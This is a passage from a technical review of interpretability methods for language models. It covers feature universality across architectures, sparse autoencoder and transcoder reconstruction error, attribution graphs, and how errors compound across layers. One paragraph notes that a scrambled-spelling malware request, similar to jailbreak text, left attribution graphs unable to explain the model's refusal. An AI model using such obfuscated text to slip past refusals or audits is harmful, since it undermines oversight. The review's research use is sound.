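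Another option is to learn features for both models together. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder, which estimates each feature's strength from each model's activations, averages the two estimates, and uses the averages to reconstruct both sets of activations. Each feature therefore has one decoder direction per model, and the relative lengths of the two directions indicate which models have the feature. The first model's share of the combined length is near 0.5 when both models have the feature and near 1 when only the first does.

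A crosscoder matches features between models automatically, but its training rewards features that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to learn shared features even where the models differ. Finding many shared features with a standard crosscoder is therefore weak evidence for universality. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one dictionary for several language models, which raises a similar question about how much of the sharing comes from the method.

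### Transformers and Mamba

In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described learned features as largely universal between models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested that claim across architectures in *Towards Universality*, comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries a running state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer.

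They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 blocks. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated with it most over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with two easier comparisons in place of Mamba:

| Source of the second set of features | Average best correlation | Loss from the previous step |
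|---|---|---|
| the same Pythia model, with retrained SAEs | 0.806 | 0.194 |
| a Pythia model trained with another seed | 0.725 | 0.081 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.044 |

The first loss is the drop from 1, the score of an SAE compared with itself. Retraining the SAEs lowered the score more than changing both the seed and the architecture of the model. Most of the shortfall between 0.681 and 1 therefore comes from the SAEs, but without the first two rows it would look like a substantial difference between transformers and Mamba.

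The loss of 0.044 may be a slight underestimate. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba's 24 SAEs and about 295,000 in the other Pythia model's 12, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. But this can't explain the overall result, because random SAEs with the same number of features would average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues also report supporting results for 2.8-billion-parameter versions of both models.

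Correlations vary widely around the average. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. One matched pair, which responds to the phrase "more or less" in both models, had a correlation of 0.83. Another pair, a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual work and a Mamba feature for long words related to books, videos and events, had a correlation below 0.4. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that simple features match more closely than complex ones, so a low correlation does not always mean that two features differ in meaning.

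A high correlation could also arise without either model having learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights learn features for single words, and two such features could match across architectures. Comparing each feature's score for Mamba with its score for the other Pythia seed removes much of this problem, because a feature for a single word should be easy to match in both. For more than 60% of features, the two scores were within 0.05 of each other.

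Neurons matched much less well, with an average of 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078. But Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, so this result is weak evidence of how well neurons match between two transformers. *What, Where, and How* cites earlier work that found that some neurons recur across training runs of GPT-2.

The matching features were also at similar relative depths. A feature at layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match around block 8 of Mamba's 24. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuits are structured similarly to those in transformers, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state at the next token's position. A researcher who expected Mamba to work like a transformer and patched only the original position could miss that information, even though the algorithm is nearly the same.

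### Where the evidence runs out

Most of these comparisons involve small models. Trott's largest model with several seeds has 410 million parameters, and the largest in Bali and colleagues' study has 124 million. The circuit comparisons across training and architecture go up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Lan and colleagues' feature comparisons go up to 9 billion.

Larger models provide different kinds of evidence. The work on GPT-4o and the models of up to 32 billion parameters compared base models with their own finetuned versions, which start from the same weights. inneratom-ai tested separately trained models of up to 35 billion parameters, but it measured how many neurons each model needs per token and did not test whether individual neurons match. The match between Arora and colleagues' hand-picked neurons and an Anthropic model's features is encouraging but covers only one prompt.

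None of these studies shows that a particular feature or circuit recurs across separately trained models at the scale of today's leading systems. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more alike. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was more similar between larger models, and he notes that this fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations converge as they grow. Bali and colleagues found that deeper models differed more between seeds. The two studies measured different things, and Trott's largest models are tiny by current standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to models hundreds of times larger.

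Testing this directly would require training a large model several times, and most developers release only one training run, often without its earlier checkpoints. Trott argues that even if researchers could automatically rerun their tools on every new model, they would still need a theory of which models are alike, and in what respects, to make sense of the results.

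## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

An explanation built from learned features covers only part of the computation, even in the model it came from. SAEs and transcoders leave a reconstruction error that can affect the model's output. Researchers measure this error by its size, by how much the model's predictions worsen without it, or by its share of the influence in a circuit, and these measures can disagree.

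### The size of the error and the damage to predictions

The normalised reconstruction error compares the squared error with the total variation in the activations:

normalised error = (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h_avg‖²)

The sums run over many tokens, and h_avg is the average activation. A value of 0.2 means the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. For a transcoder, h is the MLP layer's output.

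To measure the damage, researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation and let the later layers run. They then compare the next-token loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the rise in this loss, and also the loss recovered, which uses zero ablation as the worst case:

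loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3 and the loss with zeros is 12. Loss recovered is then 8.7 / 9, or 97%, even though the rise of 0.3 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter. The percentage is high mainly because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much.

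The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives "Mary", "John" and "her" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the correct word is "Mary", the loss doesn't change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, rises from 0 to 0.42. For this reason, wesg (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, recommends KL over loss recovered.

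### Why a small error can change the answer

Squared error treats all directions alike, but the later layers do not. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), the model can only answer "Mary" or "John", and the logit difference between them is 4 times the second number, minus 2. For simplicity, the table divides the squared error by the activation's squared length, 101:

| Activation passed on | Normalised error | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
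|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the original | 0% | 2 | 0.88 |
| (10, 0) | 1% | −2 | 0.12 |
| (7, 1) | 9% | 2 | 0.88 |

The 1% error reverses the answer, while the 9% error has no effect. Training an SAE only to reduce squared error would still favour the 1% error.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similar split in real models. The researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations in each MLP layer and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This gave a much larger squared error than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the map partly to lower the KL divergence, which gave it an advantage over a transcoder trained only on reconstruction.

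One can give SAEs the same advantage. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, finetuned some of them on a mixture of both aims:

loss = (squared error + α · β · KL) / (1 + β)

Here α rescales the KL divergence to the size of the squared error, and β sets the weight of the divergence. The two terms count equally when β is 1, and the loss is that of ordinary reconstruction training when β is 0.

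As with retrained SAEs, a low error does not mean that the features are right. In a toy model with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when an SAE was allowed too few active features, it mixed features together and so reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary did. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data but found almost none of the true features, with one recovering 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true features.

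### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

SAE errors can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size, so their size can understate the damage they do. In March 2024, wesg tested SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small by comparing each activation's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

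Neither the length of SAE reconstructions nor the combined effect of errors at neighbouring tokens explains why reconstructions harm predictions more than random points do. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect on the predictions. The extra harm also remained when the experiment changed only one token, so it did not depend on errors at neighbouring tokens reinforcing one another. It varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions doing no more harm than random points and others doing far more.

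The post called these errors "pathological" but also suggested the random baseline might be at fault. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores 500 of them. About half of a random point's squared error then falls in the ignored dimensions, while an SAE error of the same length may fall entirely in the dimensions the model uses. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so this difference alone would make the SAE error look twice as harmful.

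Later work supports that explanation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the gap disappeared under a better baseline that moved along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with changes that resemble the model's normal activity. But estimates of their harm based on random noise of the same size will still be too low.

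### The part of the error that persists

Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but they may never remove them entirely. Engels and colleagues studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using 150,000 activations, they found the matrix B that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation itself, and tested it on another 97,000:

h − ĥ = B h + remainder

Linear error is the part of an SAE's error that can be predicted linearly from the model's activations, and nonlinear error is the remainder. Linear error made up about half of the total on average, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with a linear formula explaining 70–95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

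If an SAE lacked some features, its error would consist of those features' directions, and a linear map could pick out much of it. The part of the error that a linear map can pick out may therefore contain features that a larger dictionary would learn. The remaining, nonlinear part seems to contain fewer of them. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are small, so they are only modest evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

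More worryingly, at the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. For example, if a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it nonlinear, a larger one that removes two thirds of the linear part would still leave 20%. If the trend continued, no dictionary would get below 15%. At some other layers the nonlinear part did shrink a little, so this limit may not be fixed everywhere.

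Nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Replacing the encoder with a search for the best combination of existing features cut the total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs for earlier components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear part, which suggests that some of the missing activity can be found elsewhere in the model.

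Training SAEs on a narrower subject reduces the error too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on that text, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. This would be expected if they had learned the linear features that the general SAEs missed.

### What the errors do in a circuit

SAE features don't fully reconstruct a model's activations, so circuits made from them usually include error nodes, which carry the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Even a circuit with clearly labelled features therefore depends on a part nobody has interpreted.

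In 2025, researchers studied what these nodes contribute when Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb. When they replaced the residual stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Then restoring the normal values of about 25 important features at layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that the model later turns into features the SAEs can detect.

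The errors must contain something about the particular prompt, because inserting errors from a prompt with the opposite subject number made the other verb form more likely. Part of the damage from removing the errors might still have come from making the activations so unusual that later layers stopped working. The experiments were preliminary and covered one task in one model, and the restored features did not repair all the damage.

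### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Error nodes are also central to the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw with cross-layer transcoders. Errors build up from layer to layer in a replacement model, which is one reason why even their best one matched the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

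1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoders' reconstruction plus an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Hold the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so that the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. Draw nodes for the tokens, active features, errors and likely outputs, and an edge for each contribution.
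5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

If an MLP layer writes (3, 1) and the transcoders predict (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). Adding these error terms makes the local model's output identical to the original's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the match holds only on the prompt for which the error terms were computed. The match is not evidence that the explanation is good, since even a useless transcoder would match once its errors were added. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces an influence back to one can't trace it any further.

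Ameisen and colleagues' largest set of transcoders for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. Their set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but using more features did not guarantee a more complete explanation of the more capable model.

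Figures from 2026 for open models are similar or worse. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that these transcoders explain about 70–80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, leaving 20–30% unexplained. Both models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Completeness and replacement scores

The normalised error treats every part of the missing activity as equally important. Two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced instead measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

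- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.
- Replacement is the share of complete paths, from the prompt's tokens to the output, that pass only through features.

One computes them by ignoring the signs of the edges and scaling the inputs to each node to add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges.

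Suppose a token feeds feature 1, which feeds feature 2, which feeds the output. Errors supply 20% of the input to each feature and 10% of the input to the output. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, feature 2 has a weight of 0.9 and feature 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the score is:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.84

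The replacement score tends to fall as paths get longer because it gives no credit to a path that starts at an error node, whereas the completeness score gives credit for each partly explained step.

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for two graphs of a single example prompt. The one built with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the one built with ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are nearly equal, so shorter paths in the cross-layer graph probably account for much of the gap in replacement. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

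Shorter paths are easier to read but may be wrong. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this path to features in the first layer. If the original model strengthens the concept step by step, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

*CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for its two small models, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that the method has improved. High scores can also be trivial. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph keeping every MLP neuron has a replacement score of 1, however hard it is to understand.

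Pruning has the same trade-off, because the influence of deleted nodes counts as error. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and one of 0.58. They deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which leave out even more.

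Scores on ordinary prompts are also a poor guide to performance on unusual ones. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoders did badly because the text was so unlike typical prompts. Jailbreaks often contain similar text, so the graphs may be least informative for the prompts that auditors most need to explain.

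### Missing steps that error nodes do not record

A graph can omit the most important step and still have good scores. Because the local replacement model holds attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude completes it with "Sally". The graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction step that made the model attend to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, and neither omission appears as an error node.

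Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added some of the missing steps. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on a product of the activations at two tokens. If each activation is a sum of features, a constant and an error, multiplying out the product shows which pairs of features raised the score. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle mattered at both tokens. When the researchers removed these features from the earlier token, only in the calculation of the relevant heads' attention scores, Claude predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

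This method has its own gaps. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to build the graphs, and two accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. The one they chose uses SAEs on the residual stream, but this makes the links through MLP layers nonlinear, and those links may apply only to the prompt being studied. Tokens also compete for attention, and researchers still have to search by hand for the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

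A standard graph also shows only active features, so it can miss the effect of a feature being switched off. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. When Claude invents an answer, the important event may be that these features were switched off. Researchers can find such cases by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

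In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement about prompts they chose themselves. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes and warn that even these explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word that Claude had planned in advance. In the rest, either Claude had not planned the word or the transcoders had no feature for it, and they could not tell which from the graphs. The one-quarter estimate dates from March 2025, four months before Kamath and colleagues published their method for attention.

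## Chaining explanations: how small errors compound

An explanation of a circuit that runs through many layers has to be right at each of them. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so their transcoders replace 17 MLP layers in a row. Suppose an explanation needs 17 correct steps and the steps fail independently. If each step is right 99% of the time, the whole explanation is right 84% of the time (0.99^17). That falls to 42% if each step is right 95% of the time, and to 17% at 90%.

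These percentages are hypothetical. It also isn't obvious what counts as a step, since a feature's label, a layer's reconstruction and a link between two features can each be wrong. But the arithmetic shows how an accuracy that looks excellent at one layer could be too low for a long circuit.

### Why multiplying is too simple

The calculation assumes a single chain in which every link is essential, but models often have several routes to the same answer. If two independent routes each work 42% of the time and either is enough, the answer is right 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw such redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the name-copying heads were removed. Redundancy makes the model's output more reliable without making the explanation more accurate, so a researcher who has described one route wrongly may still see the right answer and take it as confirmation.

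Steps may also fail together. If all 17 fail on the same 5% of prompts, perhaps those with scrambled spelling, the explanation is right on 95% of prompts instead of 42%. But one failure can cause the next. Transcoders are trained on the original model's activations, so an error at one layer gives the next transcoder an input unlike its training data. The explanation could then be right less often than if the steps failed independently.

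### Errors that grow or fade

Most errors are a matter of degree, so a model of their size is more realistic than a count of right and wrong steps. One simple version is:

e_next = g · e + r

Here e is the error that reaches a layer, as a fraction of the activation's length, and r is the new error that the layer adds. The factor g describes what the layer does to the incoming error, which shrinks if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. Starting from no error, with r = 0.05, the results are:

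| g | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 17 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 2.03 |

This is also only an illustration, because a real model has no single value of g. But it shows that a test over a few layers can fail to distinguish errors that level off from errors that keep growing. With g = 0.9, the error stays below 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 times the length of the activation, however many layers there are. With g = 1.1, it reaches twice that length after 17 layers.

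Values below and above 1 are both plausible. Later layers may correct an error or be insensitive to it, and an error of fixed length becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream's vectors grow longer with depth. But a small error can have a large effect if it lies in a direction to which later layers are sensitive.

The formula also assumes that all errors point in the same direction. If they point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up instead. With g = 1, the total after 17 layers is √17 × 0.05 ≈ 0.21, not 0.85. Errors that point in similar directions from layer to layer therefore do more damage than random ones of the same size.

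### Half the predictions of the original model

The harshest published test runs the full replacement model, in which each transcoder works from the output of the earlier ones. Attention layers run as usual, and nothing corrects the errors. In this test, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only 50% of prompts.

They drew the passages at random from the Pile, leaving out its books. They kept only correct predictions made with less than 80% confidence. This removed what they call "boring" tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, which a poor replacement might also get right, so the match on unfiltered text is probably higher. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the result as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, without mentioning the filter.

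Matching the top token is a crude criterion, so the 50% shouldn't be read as a measure of per-step accuracy, although 17 independent steps that were each right 96% of the time would give the same figure. A tiny error can swap two tokens to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, while a token at 0.75 may stay on top after much larger errors if the next is at 0.05. The match also covers only the output, so the replacement model could reach the right token through a different computation.

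### An exact match that proves little

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on its own prompt only because it adds each layer's error back in as a constant. An invented example shows how much this match can hide. Suppose that each of three layers in the original multiplies its input by 3, while each transcoder only multiplies by 2. On an input of 1, the error terms that make up the difference are 1, 3 and 9. They stay the same when the input changes to 2:

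| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, input 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Local replacement, input 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 18 + 9 = 27 |
| Original, input 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Local replacement, input 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 26 + 9 = 35 |

The local model matches the real one exactly for an input of 1, even though every transcoder is wrong. When the input is raised to 2, the local model is wrong, and its error grows with depth. After one layer, it predicts a change of 2, but the real change is 3. After three layers, it predicts a change of 8, but the real change is 27.

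Small error terms would be more reassuring, but even they wouldn't show that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the original layer. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the absolute value function to construct cases where the mechanisms differ, even though the transcoder is trained to match the layer's activity. An attribution graph doesn't show such a difference. As the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the attribution calculation doesn't propagate any bound on the transcoder's error.

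### Perturbing both models

Comparing how the two models respond to a change is a better test. Ameisen and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Make the same change at one token in both models, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a direction to the residual stream. The direction is random or one that a feature reads.
2. Let the change spread through the later layers, with attention patterns fixed in both models.
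3. At each later layer, subtract the activity from an unchanged run. What remains is the effect of the change.
4. Compare the two effects by their cosine similarity and their normalised squared error.

One layer after the change, the effects agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over the following layers.

Some geometry helps to interpret these figures. If the real effect has length 1, the predicted effect has length s and their cosine similarity is c, the squared error is:

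error = 1 + s² − 2sc

With c = 0.8 and s = 1, the error is 0.4. The published averages therefore fit a prediction that is about the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction. Predicting no effect would give an error of 1. A prediction twice as long as the real effect, at the same angle, would give an error of 1.8.

The direction of the predicted effect drifted gradually, but its size could be wrong to a degree that Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic. They suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are responsible. In the original model, normalisation divides a longer residual stream vector by a larger number, which limits its growth. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it lacks this limit.

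Dictionaries of all sizes predicted the direction of an intervention's effect with similar accuracy, though the largest did slightly worse, and larger dictionaries made worse errors in the effect's magnitude. Yet larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately and matched more of the original model's top tokens. Someone who chose a dictionary by those two scores could end up with one that predicts the effects of interventions less well.

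An attribution graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's effect a few layers later than about its effect in the last layers, and more reliable about the direction of an effect than its strength. Even this may overstate its reliability, because attention patterns were fixed in both models, so the test could not detect disagreements that arise when a change makes the model attend to different tokens.

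### Following an intervention along a path

Researchers usually want to check one path rather than a whole replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect one another most, although a rank correlation does not test whether they predict the sizes of those effects.

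Part of this kind of agreement is automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. With attention patterns fixed, A's direct effect on B follows almost entirely from the transcoders' weights, so turning A down is nearly certain to reduce B. Ameisen and colleagues note that the informative part is the effect on C and the word.

Their addition example passes this harder test quite well. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for "6 + 9" and for a sum ending in 5 also weakened, while those for the approximate size of the sum were mostly unaffected. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92.

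Other choices make the tests easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. In an acronym-completion example, reversing the only feature in one group barely affected the answer, and a clear effect required five times the original strength in the opposite direction. Such results support the general shape of a path, but not the strength of each link.

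### Shorter paths and missing steps

If errors build up with every step, using fewer steps is one remedy. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to cut the path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step were right 90% of the time, that cut would raise the chance of a correct path from 68% to 78%. Shorter paths also reduce the risk of what they call "chain-breaking", where one missing feature makes it impossible to trace a path back any further.

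The advantage was smaller in the perturbation tests. Both kinds of transcoder predicted directions about equally accurately. Ordinary transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but their errors built up slightly faster over several layers with the largest dictionaries.

The drawback is that the shortcut may not exist in the original model. In the Copenhagen–Denmark example, ordinary transcoders show a chain of repeated Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph leaves out both.

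Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network with four true-or-false inputs, whose computation they knew. The first layer computed whether the inputs in each of two pairs differed, and the second checked whether both pairs did. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. Ordinary transcoders recovered the real two-step computation.

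The post traces the problem to the sparsity penalty, which increases only a little when an active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one, so four vectors of length 1 count as √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would count as 4. Training therefore favours one early feature that writes to many layers over a series of features that follow the model's own steps.

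Lange and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the contribution to the top token when the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contribution rose fairly evenly with depth when they used ordinary transcoders. The two tools also gave different explanations of how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer graph, which made the answer look purely memorised.

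The evidence from Gemma is weaker than that from the toy example because nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the extra steps could be artefacts of the ordinary transcoders. The transcoders also came from different public collections, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. The post's preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, but the post does not test it. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

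### Training several layers together

Another remedy is to train the transcoders together so that the whole replacement model predicts text well. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLP layers and measured the rise in next-token loss, which was 2.71 for the original model. In one condition, each transcoder read the activity of the untouched original. In the other, it read activity that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives results for ordinary transcoders:

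| Training | Rise in loss under the same condition | Rise in loss under a different condition |
|---|---|---|
| each layer separately | 0.13–0.19, one layer replaced | 0.56–0.99, all four replaced |
| together, on clean input | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| together, on input with errors | 0.32 at best | about 1.6–2.2 |

With separate training, replacing all four layers did somewhat more damage than the sum of the four individual effects. Replacing a single layer caused a rise of 0.13 to 0.19, which would total 0.52 to 0.76 over four layers, but the measured rise was 0.56 to 0.99. The extra damage is modest, but the model has only four layers.

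Training the transcoders together reduced the damage when the test matched the training, but the loss rose far more when it didn't. A rise of 3.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 33. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying the layers they replaced. Cross-layer transcoders behaved the same way. A replacement model can therefore have a low loss even if no single transcoder describes its layer correctly, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to explain the model one step at a time.

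SAEs have a similar trade-off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work that trained SAEs on the model's final predictions instead of on reconstruction. With the same number of active features, these SAEs harmed the predictions less. But when researchers trained on the predictions alone, the features changed with the random seed and the computation followed a different path through the model.

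Bushnaq and colleagues' own method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces instead of using transcoders. These pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights. A separate network estimates which pieces matter on each token, and training requires the model to keep working when the others are partly or wholly removed in many combinations. On average, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use mattered on each token. When the researchers replaced only MLP layers, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42, whether they replaced one layer or all four and whichever kind of input they used. This consistency came with somewhat worse results than the best transcoders achieved in the condition they were trained for.

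### Residualised SAEs

SAEs for different layers partly duplicate each other's work, because much of the residual stream at one layer comes unchanged from earlier ones. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the predictable part before training each SAE. They fit a linear map from an earlier layer's activity to a later layer's and train the later SAE on what is left:

remainder = h_later − (A · h_earlier + c)

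The matrix A and the vector c come from a sample of 500,000 tokens. When the SAE is in use, the method applies the same map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output. If an early error travels mostly through this linear route, subtracting the prediction removes it from the later SAE's input, making that input more like the data the SAE was trained on.

In Gemma 2 9B, they replaced the residual stream with SAE reconstructions at four to seven of the 42 layers, in sequence during a single run. The loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised ones. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell to between a fifth and an eleventh of its normal value with ordinary SAEs, and to between a half and a third with residualised ones. Residualised SAEs did much less damage, but they still badly degraded the model, even though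 most layers had no replacement.

When the residualised SAEs were instead given activations from an unmodified run, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. The difference suggests that most of the added loss comes from errors passing through later layers rather than from each reconstruction alone. Part of the difference comes from the test itself, though, because replacing the damaged stream with a reconstruction of the normal one also removes much of the error that arose in between.

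Poduval and colleagues also measured whether damage at several layers adds up:

overinteraction = (rise in loss with all layers replaced) − (sum of the rises with each layer replaced alone)

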